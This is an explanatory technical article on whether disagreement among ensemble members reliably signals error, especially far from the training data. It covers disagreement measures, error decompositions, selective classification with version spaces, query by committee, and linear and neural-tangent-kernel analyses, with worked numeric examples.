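# Does ensemble disagreement reliably signal low confidence, especially far from the training data?

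## What does ensemble disagreement measure?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that learn the same task and whose predictions are combined by a simple rule, usually an average or a vote. Engineers first used ensembles because the combined prediction tends to be more accurate than a typical member's. Members often give different answers to the same input, and engineers later saw that the spread of those answers, called disagreement, can be a sign that the combined prediction deserves little trust. For example, a hospital could send a scan to a radiologist whenever five models split three to two over it, and accept the prediction without that review when they all agree.

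Ensemble disagreement is a useful warning only if errors are frequent when the members' predictions differ widely and rare when they differ little. Engineers can check this on inputs that resemble the training data, because they have labelled test examples of that kind. They can seldom check it on inputs unlike anything in training, where a warning would be most useful.

Confidence, unlike disagreement, is the probability a system assigns to its prediction being right, whether or not that probability is justified. A single classifier already outputs a confidence, because it divides a total probability of 1 among the possible classes, while disagreement requires more than one model. Many systems treat a narrow spread in the models' predictions as a reason for high confidence, and judging whether that is justified requires knowing exactly what the spread measures.

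### Where the differences come from

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) noted that a million identical networks carry no more information than one. An ensemble therefore needs a source of variation, and for neural networks the simplest is the randomness of training. Each run starts from random weights and adjusts them as examples arrive in random order, so two runs of the same program on the same data produce different networks. A deep ensemble is a set of such networks that share an architecture and training data and differ only in starting weights and data order. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed the method as a way to estimate uncertainty and recommended five members. Five remains a common choice, and adding more brings diminishing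 returns, according to Gillis and Trappenberg's (2026) survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

Resampling the data is an older method. In bagging, each member trains on N examples drawn with replacement from a training set of N. The probability that a given example is never drawn is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is close to 37% when N is large, so each member sees about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues got worse results with bagging than with the full data set, since deep networks generally perform better with more data. Krogh and Vedelsby withheld a different slice of the data from each member and tested the member on that slice. They also mentioned the more radical option of mixing networks with different architectures or entirely different kinds of model.

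How an ensemble is built affects how its disagreement should be interpreted. Gillis and Trappenberg cite BatchEnsemble, a lightweight scheme whose members share most of their weights and compute nearly identical functions. Such members will agree on almost any input, so a low disagreement score gives almost no information about the particular input.

### Three measures of spread

The crudest measure is the vote split. Each member names its most probable class and one counts the votes. With nₖ of M votes for class k, the entropy of the vote,

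−Σₖ (nₖ/M) log₂ (nₖ/M),

turns the count into a single number, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and grows as the votes fall more evenly. One can also take the share of pairs of members that differ. In a three-to-two split that is 6 pairs out of 10.

Variance keeps more of the information. Suppose the task is to predict a quantity such as a temperature, member m predicts vₘ, and the members' average is v̄. The variance is

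(1/M) Σₘ (vₘ − v̄)²,

though some authors divide by M − 1. In classification the same formula applies to the probabilities that the members give to a class. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the disagreement score in *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), where a deep ensemble separates real astronomical detections from artefacts.

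Mutual information is the standard measure in classification. It rests on entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a probability distribution, which is H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) log₂ p(k) and comes in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has none. Write pₘ for member m's class probabilities and p̄ for their average. The mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions:

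I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ).

H(p̄) is the total uncertainty of the combined prediction. Subtracting the uncertainty within each member leaves the part due to differences between members. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give an equivalent form, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another) between each member's prediction and the mean prediction. The formula is still used, for instance in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026).

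Four ensembles of five members, each choosing between class A and class B, show how the measures behave.

| Probability of A, by member | Vote | Variance | Entropy of average (bits) | Average member entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | tied | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3–2 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 3–2 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
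| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five members that all predict 50/50 are as unsure as a classifier can be, but they do not disagree. When three members give A a probability of 1 and two give B a probability of 1, the average is 60/40 and its entropy is about 0.97 bits, all of it due to disagreement. The ensemble that leans mildly in both directions has the same vote split but only 0.03 bits of mutual information. Whether that input counts as contested therefore depends on the measure. Wimmer and colleagues see a defect in mutual information. When an ensemble's predicted probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, one would naturally call that complete ignorance, but the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, compared with a full bit for an ensemble that splits evenly between two certainties.

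Variance and mutual information agree closely when the spread is small. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) derives a class-by-class link between them from a second-order approximation of the entropy. In such an approximation, each class contributes half its variance divided by its average probability, and the sum is divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. For the mild ensemble in the table, this gives 0.028 bits, which is correct to three decimals. The approximation is less accurate for the ensemble whose members are certain of opposite answers, where it gives 0.72 bits and the exact value is 0.97.

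### What the spread implies about error

Krogh and Vedelsby worked out how disagreement relates to error when the task is to predict a number and the measure of error is the squared distance from the truth. Let f be the true value at some input. Each member's miss splits into two parts at the ensemble's average:

f − vₘ = (f − v̄) + (v̄ − vₘ).

Square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(f − v̄) times the average of (v̄ − vₘ), and that average is zero because v̄ is the mean of the vₘ. What remains is

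(1/M) Σₘ (f − vₘ)² = (f − v̄)² + (1/M) Σₘ (vₘ − v̄)²,

or in words: average member error = ensemble error + variance. Krogh and Vedelsby call the variance "ambiguity", and they prove the identity for weighted averages too, provided the weights are positive and sum to one. It holds at every single input, for any kind of model.

If five members predict 2.0, 2.2, 1.9, 2.1 and 1.8, their average is 2.0 and their variance is 0.02. If the truth is 2, the ensemble's squared error is 0 and the members' average squared error is 0.02. If the truth is 5, these errors are 9 and 9.02. The disagreement is 0.02 in both cases because the formula for the variance does not include the true value, f. This also makes disagreement convenient, since we can compute it on inputs whose true value is unknown.

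The members' average squared error is thus at least as large as their disagreement, but the ensemble's own squared error can be larger or smaller. For example, two members that predict 0 and 4 have a variance of 4, but their average is exactly right if the truth is 2. A wide spread proves that some members are wrong, but members that agree closely could still be wrong by any amount, unless there is some further reason to think that members that agree are right.

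Near the training examples, error and disagreement are both low because training pushes every member towards the known answers. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on a square wave and found the correlation between error and disagreement "quite strong, although not perfect". They then used disagreement to select training data, adding whichever of 800 random candidates the members disagreed on most. The ensemble reached a significantly lower error than one trained on random examples. Selecting data this way requires only a lower bound on the members' error, since a large spread guarantees that at least some members have something to learn. Accepting a prediction because the members agree requires an upper bound on error, which the identity does not provide.

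Wood and colleagues proved a counterpart for classification in 2023, and Gillis and Trappenberg set it out. It measures error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, and combines the members' predictions with a normalised geometric mean instead of the usual average. The ensemble's loss then equals the average member's loss minus the average divergence between the combined prediction and the members. Here too, the divergence can be zero while the loss is very large, which happens when all the members give nearly all the probability to the same wrong class.

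### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually say that disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more training data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or overlapping classes, and it remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Wimmer and colleagues list its sources as including measurement error, random physical quantities, and inputs that don't contain enough information to determine the answer. In the standard reading, the members' average entropy is the aleatoric part of the total uncertainty, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. Numerical predictions can be split similarly if each member predicts a noise variance along with its value. The total variance is then the average of the predicted noise variances, which is the aleatoric part, plus the variance of the predicted values, which is the epistemic part. If the five members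 above each predict a noise variance of 0.5, the total is 0.52, of which 0.50 is aleatoric. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that this variance-based split loosely matches mutual information when each member's prediction is close to a bell curve of constant width.

Disagreement should identify the cases where labelling more examples would help, which total entropy cannot do because it can be just as high for a photograph too blurred to recognise as for an unfamiliar one.

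But this calculation does not reliably separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Five members that all output 50/50 may have learned from thousands of examples that the classes overlap evenly, or they may all default to 50/50 because they lack data. The mutual information is zero in both cases, so the standard reading attributes the whole bit of uncertainty to noise. Wimmer and colleagues argue more generally that epistemic uncertainty makes estimates of aleatoric uncertainty less reliable, because those estimates come from models that have not finished learning. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that mutual information is a Bayesian quantity, the reduction in uncertainty about the label that would follow from learning the correct model parameters. It therefore presupposes a probability distribution over those parameters, whereas a five-member deep ensemble provides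 only five draws from whatever distribution its training procedure happens to produce. Wimmer and colleagues expect that ensembles of only five to ten members will systematically miss some possibilities, and that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty will suffer most. Disagreement measures ignorance only to the extent that the members represent the range of answers the data leave open.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the reject option

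An input can be unfamiliar in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can lie in an empty region, a part of the input space with few or no training examples, or it can be out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data. An OOD input need not lie in an empty region. Suppose a skin lesion classifier is trained on photographs from one clinic and used in another. Its inputs are now OOD because the mix of patients and cameras has changed, yet most of the new photographs may closely resemble old ones. Conversely, if a patient at the first clinic has a condition so rare that the training set contains no case of it, that patient's photograph comes from the training distribution but lies in an empty region. Researchers hope disagreement will serve as a warning in empty regions, where no data constrain the ensemble members' predictions, which might therefore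 differ. Experiments, however, mostly use OOD data sets, such as photographs of house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

When a system detects that a prediction may be wrong, it can use a reject option, a rule that withholds the prediction and hands the case to a fallback or a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form, which scores each prediction and rejects those on the wrong side of a threshold. A strict threshold raises the accuracy of the remaining predictions but lowers coverage, the share of inputs that get a prediction. If a rejection is one-fifth as bad as an error, the best policy is to reject whenever the probability of error exceeds 20%. This policy, known as Chow's rule (1970), assumes that the system's probabilities are the true ones.

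Hendrickx and colleagues separate rejection for ambiguity, where the classes overlap or the model cannot express the true relation, from rejection for novelty, where the input is too far from the training examples. They place ensemble disagreement under ambiguity. They note that most classifiers model how labels depend on inputs, not where inputs tend to lie, so they are poor at recognising novelty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were more hopeful. They held that a network should output high uncertainty when shown a completely different data set, and they proposed this as a test of their method.

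*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) argues that a reject rule can ignore most of the spread. The decision should depend on whether the gap between the two leading classes is large relative to the members' disagreement about those two, so disagreement over unlikely classes is irrelevant.

### How to score a warning signal

A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The most common summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues stress that calibration is independent of accuracy. For example, a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but of little use. Calibration also depends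 on the inputs. As Gillis and Trappenberg point out, a system that is calibrated on familiar data can still be confidently wrong on shifted data.

The usual tests check only whether a disagreement score ranks inputs correctly, because the score is not a probability. AUROC is the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a higher score than a random familiar one, and random scores would give 50%. If three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and two OOD inputs score 0.3 and 0.5, the OOD input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

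FPR@95 is closer to how an operator would use the score. The threshold is set to correctly classify 95% of one kind of input, familiar or OOD, and FPR@95 is the share of the other kind that it misclassifies, so lower is better. Papers differ over which kind supplies the 95%, so their figures may not be comparable. A score can do well on AUROC and badly on FPR@95. If every OOD input scores just above 90% of the familiar ones, the AUROC is 90%, but a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs also accepts every OOD input, so the FPR@95 is 100%.

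Both metrics test whether a score identifies unfamiliar inputs, but not whether the predictions on those inputs were wrong. Testing that requires a curve of accuracy against the share of rejected inputs, or an experiment that measures the effect of rejecting inputs.

### Five forecasts and a planner

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, ran an experiment of the latter kind on recorded traffic. A neural network read ten time steps of a vehicle's motion and predicted the next thirty. The fallback was a planner, which assumes that drivers want to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions, and computes the path that best serves those aims. The planner was less accurate on ordinary traffic but much steadier on unusual traffic, so it made sense to use the network by default and switch to the planner when the traffic was too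 unfamiliar for the network to predict well.

They tried disagreement as one of the signals for switching from the network to the planner. They trained five networks with the same structure and data but different starting weights and orders of examples. For each input, they took each network's most probable path and computed the variance of the five final positions along the x and y axes. The planner took over if the larger variance reached a threshold tuned on the training data. For comparison, they also trained a classifier to recognise bad predictions, using the network's own failures on the training data.

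Sun and colleagues then changed the test conditions in three ways, each tested separately: vehicles left a roundabout by exits absent from training, vehicles drove on new maps, or the observed positions had noise added. The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual paths.

| Method | New exits | New maps | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
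| Planner alone | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Switch on disagreement | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
| Switch by trained classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |

Switching to the planner when the networks disagreed cut the network's error by 45% to 68%. On familiar traffic it barely raised the error, from 0.53 to 0.55 metres in the roundabout experiment. Disagreement was clearly useful as a warning, but it missed many errors. With new exits and with noise, using the planner alone would have worked better than switching, and the classifier beat disagreement under all three shifts. Sun and colleagues attribute the shortfall to inputs for which all five networks predicted the same wrong path.

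They describe their networks as simple and warn that the results are very sensitive to how one measures the spread. The variance of the final position was the best of several measures they tried. But five paths that end at the same point count as full agreement, even if one of them runs off the road on the way.

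## When does agreement guarantee a correct answer?

Without further assumptions, models that agree can be wrong by any amount. One guarantee from learning theory applies when the true function belongs to the class of models the learner considers, for example all straight-line boundaries, and every training label is correct. The functions in the class that fit all the training data make up the version space, a term Tom Mitchell introduced in 1977. The true function is one of them, so if they all give the same answer at some input, that answer is correct.

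Agreement guarantees a correct answer here because the true function is itself in the version space. It belongs to the class, and it fits the training labels because they come from it. So if every function in the version space gives the same answer at an input, the true function gives that answer too. The argument doesn't depend on how far the input is from the training examples or which distribution it came from, so the guarantee is as good in a region with no training examples as it is in the middle of the data.

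Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line, with negative examples at 0, 1 and 2 and positive examples at 6, 7 and 8. The class consists of threshold classifiers, which answer positive at or above some threshold and negative below it. The thresholds that fit the data, which form the version space, are those above 2 and up to 6. They all answer negative at 1 and positive at 7, but they disagree at 5, where thresholds up to 5 answer positive and higher ones answer negative. At 100 they all answer positive, which is correct if the truth is a threshold classifier, even though the nearest training example is 92 units away.

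### Answering only on unanimity

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) turns the guarantee into a reject option called the consistent selective strategy. The learner picks any function from the version space, uses it wherever the whole version space agrees, and rejects every other input. Under the two assumptions, its predictions are never wrong.

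El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no strategy with the same certainty can answer more often. Suppose another strategy answers at 5. If it answers positive, the true threshold could be 5.5, and if it answers negative, the true threshold could be 4.5. Both thresholds fit the data, so either answer could be wrong. The same reasoning applies to any hypothesis class, at any input where hypotheses in the version space disagree. They point out that, unlike the usual reject option, this rule does not set a cut-off on a continuous score.

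A version space is usually too large to list, but the learner can check whether all its functions agree on a new input without listing them. It adds the input to the training set with a positive label and looks for a function in the class that fits everything, then does the same with a negative label. If both searches succeed, it rejects the input. For the input 5, thresholds of 4 and 5.5 show that both labels are possible. For the input 100, a negative label is impossible because a threshold above 100 would misclassify the examples at 6, 7 and 8. With straight-line boundaries, each search is a fast check of whether a line can separate two sets of points. Some later algorithms search for a disagreeing neural network in a similar way.

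The price of certainty is lower coverage. For a class of |F| functions and m training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

coverage ≥ 1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where the number of possible inputs replaces |F| if it is smaller. With 100 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 5%, the strategy answers at least 99.3% of new inputs from the training distribution. With a million functions the right-hand side is negative, so the formula guarantees no coverage at all. Ordinary learning, which always answers, has an error bound that grows only with the logarithm of |F|. For the same million functions and 10,000 examples, it guarantees an error rate below 0.17% with the same probability. Never being wrong is thus much more expensive than rarely being wrong, and El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that in the worst case the coverage bound cannot be improved by more than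 a constant factor.

With an infinite class of hypotheses, coverage can stay at zero however many training examples the learner has. El-Yaniv and Wiener give an example in which the inputs lie on two arcs in the plane, bulging towards each other, and a straight line separates the positive arc from the negative one. On the positive side, the classifiers in the version space all agree only inside a polygon whose corners are training examples. The polygon touches the arc only at those corners, so a new point on the arc almost certainly falls outside it, and some line that fits the training data will put that point on the negative side. If the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussians instead, coverage approaches 100% as the data grow. The bound on the shortfall is of order (log m)^(d²)/m, where m is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, the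 numerator is the hundredth power of log m, which makes the bound useless for any realistic data set.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) expresses the optimal coverage as 1 minus the probability that a new input lands where the version space disagrees. That probability depends on the input distribution. If the distribution changes, the strategy's answers are still correct, but it may give far fewer of them. In the threshold example, it would give no answers for inputs between 2 and 6. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) treats this case, with separate training and test distributions and a fixed penalty for each abstention. It still assumes that the true function belongs to a known family, as does the more recent *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026).

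### What a wrong label does

A single wrong label can break the guarantee. Suppose the true threshold is 5, and someone adds an example at 5.5 and mistakenly labels it negative. Only thresholds above 5.5 and up to 6 now fit, which excludes the true one. They all classify 5.2 as negative, but it is positive. The mistake also makes agreement more common, because it shrinks the version space from 4 units to half a unit. If the example at 8 had been mislabeled as negative instead, no threshold would fit.

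El-Yaniv and Wiener accept that perfect learning makes little sense when labels are noisy. In a follow-up, *Agnostic Selective Classification*, they aim only to match the best function in the class, while rejecting a region of inputs that shrinks as the training data grow. The learner keeps every function whose training error is close to the lowest and answers only where all of these functions agree. According to *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015), under suitable conditions the learner's error on the inputs it answers is, with high probability, no higher than the best function's error on those inputs.

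This guarantee is much weaker. If the best function is wrong on 10% of the answered inputs, the unanimous answers can be too. "Best" also means best on the training distribution, so the best function can still be wrong everywhere else.

### Disagreement as a guide to labelling

Polling the version space predates the consistent selective strategy and was first used to decide which inputs to label. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that their test for unanimity closely resembles a 1994 algorithm by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which requests labels only where members of the version space disagree. In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky had proposed an approximation that needs less computation. Their algorithm draws an even number of members at random from the version space, finds an input that half classify as positive and half as negative, and requests its label.

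With a large committee, each label eliminates about half of the version space, whatever its value. In the threshold example, a label at 4 cuts the version space from 4 units to 2, and ten such labels cut it to about 0.004. Labels for random inputs are much less efficient because fewer of these inputs fall inside the version space as it shrinks, so the error falls only in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

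Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) analysed a committee of two in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*. Their algorithm reads a stream of unlabelled inputs and requests a label whenever two random members of the version space disagree. If a share F of the version space classifies an input as positive, the two members disagree with probability 2F(1 − F). In the threshold example, with all thresholds equally likely, F is 3/4 at the input 5, so the probability of disagreement is 3/8.

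Freund and colleagues assume that the true function is drawn at random from a known prior distribution over the class and that the labels have no noise. Given the labels, the true function has the same distribution over the version space as the ensemble members. The probability that a random member is wrong therefore equals the probability that two random members disagree, which extends the guarantee to cases where the members do not all agree.

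The algorithm stops once its two members agree on enough inputs in a row. With an error tolerance of 5% and a 5% allowed chance of failure, about 180 consecutive agreements are enough after ten labels. The result applies only to the average error rate on inputs from the same stream, so a run of agreements on familiar inputs is no evidence about unfamiliar ones.

The prior does not have to be exactly right. If the true probability of every set of functions is at most λ times its probability under the assumed prior, the error bound grows by a factor of at most λ². But if the prior gives zero probability to functions that could be true, no such λ exists and the bound fails. So this version also requires the class to contain the true function.

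### From the version space to a trained ensemble

The members of a deep ensemble are not a fair sample of the version space. Seung and colleagues observed that training algorithms typically yield single points in the version space and no global information about it. In their simulations, they trained a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, until it fitted the data, then moved its weights at random within the version space before using it as a committee member. Deep ensembles omit this random step and use the networks as training leaves them.

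A learner that always places the threshold midway between the nearest negative and positive examples picks 4 every time on the line, so a thousand runs all classify 5 as positive. Yet a quarter of the version space classifies 5 as negative, and if the true threshold is 5.5, all thousand runs are wrong. The runs agree because the learner always uses the same rule to choose among functions that fit the data equally well, so further runs would give the same answer.

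Small ensembles can agree by chance even when their members are drawn fairly. Five thresholds drawn evenly from the version space all give the same answer at 5 about 24% of the time, while twenty do so only 0.3% of the time. Adding members makes chance agreement less likely but doesn't correct a bias that all the members share.

Every threshold in the complete version space labels 100 positive, but this agreement guarantees a correct answer only if the true function is a threshold. Suppose the inputs are doses of a drug and a positive label means that the patient improved. Doses up to 2 did nothing, doses from 6 to 8 worked, and a dose of 100 may well be poisonous. If the drug works only between 5 and 50, the true function is an interval. A threshold of 5 fits all the training data and would pass any test on doses up to 8, but it is wrong at 100, as is every other threshold in the version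 space.

If the class includes intervals as well as thresholds, the functions in the version space still agree at 7, because 7 lies between two positive examples and any threshold or interval that fits the data must include it. At 100 they now disagree, because an interval that ends at 9 fits the data as well as one that ends at 200. The change from agreement to disagreement at 100 comes only from the change of class, since the data and the input are the same as before.

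One can also choose a class of functions that all agree near the training examples but not far from them, as Khosravani (2026) does in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*. A function's margin for a label is the score it gives that label minus its highest score for any other label. Khosravani's class contains only functions whose margins change by at most L per unit of distance. If they all have a margin of at least μ for the correct label at a training example, then at distance r from that example their margins are still at least μ − Lr, so they all give that label when r is less than μ/L. With μ and L both equal to 1, the learner on the line answers only within 1 unit of a training example and abstains at both 5 and 100.

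That is much more sensible behaviour far from the data, but it too rests on an assumption about the true function. Khosravani derives both constants from a trained classifier, measures distance in a network's feature space, and states that the method certifies agreement, not correctness. The unanimous answer is correct only if the true function obeys the same limits.

A larger class is more likely to contain the truth, but its version space is unanimous on fewer inputs. At the extreme, if a class can fit any labels, the functions in its version space disagree at every input outside the training set, and the consistent selective strategy rejects all of those inputs. Neural networks large enough to memorise arbitrary labels come close to this extreme. When five such networks agree on an input far from the data, the whole version space almost certainly does not, so their agreement must come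 mostly from how training picks functions from it.

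## Why would models disagree where they have no data?

The usual explanation is that nothing makes models agree where they have no data. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive explainer from March 2023, states that there are generally "no constraints on a model's predictive behavior away from the training data". Separately trained models therefore give different answers there. One classifier of handwritten digits might be certain that a picture of a shoe is a 2 while another is certain that it is a 7, and their average would be much less confident than either.

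Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, describe a more careful version of the intuition before disputing it. With unlimited data, all members should converge to the same prediction, so if they differ in some region, it probably has too little data. This makes disagreement evidence of missing data, but a warning signal needs the converse, that missing data lead to disagreement. The learner that always chose the midpoint threshold is a counterexample to that converse. In a deep ensemble, members can differ only because of their random starting weights or the random order of the training examples.

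### A feature that never varies

A linear model with two features shows what these sources of randomness contribute. Suppose a courier company wants to predict delivery times in minutes from the distance in kilometres (feature 1) and the depth of snow in centimetres (feature 2), and all its data come from one summer. The model is

prediction = w₁ × distance + w₂ × snow,

and snow is zero in every training example. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. For squared error, the step for each weight is proportional to the sum, over the training examples, of

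(actual time − predicted time) × value of the feature.

This sum is always zero for w₂, so w₂ stays at its random starting value no matter how long training lasts. Every member's w₁ moves to the same value, the one that best fits the data. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call the directions in which the inputs never vary a "frozen subspace" because no learning occurs there.

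When 10 centimetres of snow fall in winter, each member adds 10 times its own starting value of w₂ to its prediction. If the starting values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the predictions have a standard deviation of 10 minutes. If the starting standard deviation is 0.01, that of the predictions is 0.1 minutes, or six seconds. Suppose each centimetre of snow really adds 5 minutes, so the true delay is 50 minutes. With the smaller starting standard deviation, every member predicts almost no delay, so they are all wrong by about 50 minutes but differ by only a few seconds.

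The first ensemble's average is wrong by roughly as much, but its spread is large enough to notice. Both spreads would be the same even if snow had no effect on deliveries, because they depend on a scale the engineer chose before seeing any data.

Advani and Saxe find that networks with many weights relative to the number of examples need small starting weights for low error. In their analysis, the true weights and the starting weights are both random, and the expected squared error of a member's weight in a frozen direction is the sum of the two variances. If the standard deviation is 5 for the true weights and 0.01 for the starting weights, the expected squared error is 25.0001, and disagreement reflects only the 0.0001 contributed by the starting weights.

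Engineers also often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Fitting the data keeps w₁ near the value that fits, but nothing counteracts the shrinking of w₂, so w₂ goes to zero in every member. The members then agree about snow, but the 50-minute error remains. *Minnorm training* (2018) proposes another procedure that decays the weights in frozen directions, and finds that the test error then no longer depends on the starting scale. This improves accuracy, but it removes the only source of disagreement about snow.

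Resampling the data, or bagging, does not bring the disagreement back. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider bagging a good way to create variety among learners that would otherwise all reach the same solution, as linear models do on the directions the data cover. But snow is zero in every resample of the summer data, so members that start from the same weights keep the same w₂ and can differ only in how they use distance. Shuffling the examples leaves w₂ unchanged for the same reason.

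### Disagreement depends on direction, not distance

The same reasoning gives a formula for linear models with any number of features. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only within the span of the data, which is the set of all such combinations. Split a new input x into a part inside the span and a remainder x⊥ at right angles to it. Members trained to completion agree on the part inside the span. On the remainder, each member still uses its starting weights. If these are independent and have variance σ², then

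variance of the predictions = σ² ‖x⊥‖²,

where ‖x⊥‖² is the squared length of the remainder. With 10 centimetres of snow, x⊥ is (0, 10) and the variance is 100σ².

The formula doesn't include the training labels or the distance to the nearest training example. A linear ensemble disagrees about new combinations of features but not about extreme values of familiar combinations. If the summer deliveries were all shorter than 20 kilometres, a 1,000-kilometre delivery in July is far from the data but within their span, so the members agree on it exactly, even though the driver would have to stop for the night. If two features were always equal in training, the members agree at (100, 100), but at (10, 0) the remainder is (5, −5) and the variance is 50σ².

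A tiny amount of data can eliminate the disagreement and leave a large error. Suppose one training day had a millimetre of snow, which delayed the delivery by half a minute, and something unrelated delayed it by another minute. The members all fit the full 1.5-minute delay to 0.1 centimetres of snow, so they learn a w₂ of 15 instead of 5. At 10 centimetres of snow, they all predict a delay of 150 minutes, which is 100 too many.

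But they take a long time to reach that agreement. In Advani and Saxe's equations, a fraction e^(−λt) of the initial difference between two members remains after training time t. λ is the sum of the squared input values in that direction, and the unit of time depends on the step size. Here λ is about 0.01, so 37% of the difference remains at t = 100. Disagreement about rare features can therefore depend on when the engineer stops training.

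The formula also implies that disagreement can rank inputs correctly by expected error even when its size is wrong by a constant factor. This holds if the true weights outside the span are like random draws, because inputs with a larger remainder then have a larger expected error. If the true weights have a standard deviation of 5 and the starting weights have one of 0.01, multiplying the spread by 500 would correct it. But the company cannot learn that factor from data in which snow is always zero.

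### Very wide networks

Very wide neural networks are nonlinear in their inputs but nearly linear in their weights. The more units each layer has, the less each weight needs to move in training, so the network stays close to a linear approximation around its starting weights. In that approximation, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights replace the input features. The neural tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′), is the inner product of these gradients at two inputs, and it measures how much a training step on x′ changes the prediction at x. At infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random start and stays constant during training.

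He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, use this theory to split a trained member's prediction into a shared part and a random part. With a single training example x₁, labelled y₁, the prediction is

f(x) = q y₁ + [f₀(x) − q f₀(x₁)], where q = Θ(x, x₁) / Θ(x₁, x₁)

and f₀ is the function that the network computed before training. The first term is the same for every member. The bracket contains the random starting function at x, minus the part of it that training has cancelled. If K is the covariance of the starting functions, the members' variance is

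K(x, x) + q² K(x₁, x₁) − 2q K(x, x₁).

Suppose the starting functions have variance 1 everywhere. At the training example, q and the covariance are both 1, so the variance of the trained members is 0. At an input where q and the covariance are both 0.5, the variance is 0.75. Where both have fallen to 0, it is 1, the same as for untrained networks. With many training examples, q becomes a list of weights, but the structure is the same.

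The common intuition is partly right for such networks, because disagreement is zero at the data and grows as the data's influence weakens. How quickly that influence weakens, if at all, depends on the architecture. In the linear model, q increases in proportion to distance along feature 1. Google PAIR similarly shows that linear and piecewise linear ensembles trained on the same points are uncertain in very different places.

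As in the linear model, the variance formula contains no labels. In random network distillation, one network learns to imitate another whose random weights stay fixed, and the first network's errors serve as a measure of an input's novelty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, at infinite width, half the expected squared error of the imitation equals the variance of a deep ensemble at every input. The imitation uses the training inputs but not their labels. Suppose the same photographs are labelled by species for one task and by camera model for another. Infinitely wide ensembles trained on the two tasks with squared error would have the same expected disagreement about each new photograph, even if generalizing to new photographs were much harder on one task.

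They also derive how much the measured variance fluctuates in a small ensemble. With M members, the measured variance equals the true variance multiplied by a chi-squared variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by M − 1. For five members, the standard deviation of the measured variance is 71% of the true variance, and the measured variance has about a 6% chance of being less than a fifth of the true variance.

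### Is the spread a Bayesian posterior?

In Freund and colleagues' analysis, disagreement matched the probability of error because the algorithm drew its members from the posterior, the prior distribution over functions updated on the data. A deep ensemble's disagreement would have a similar justification if its members were also draws from a posterior.

Bobby He and colleagues show that this interpretation fails for standard ensembles of infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. It would require the covariance K of the starting functions to be a multiple of the tangent kernel Θ. But Θ equals K plus a contribution from the weights before the final layer, and the starting functions lack the corresponding variance. Adding a fixed random function to each member supplies this missing variance. The researchers prove that the resulting posterior variance is never smaller than the standard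 ensemble's. In a toy experiment with 20 noisy samples of x sin x, grouped in two clusters, the standard ensemble was overconfident away from the data.

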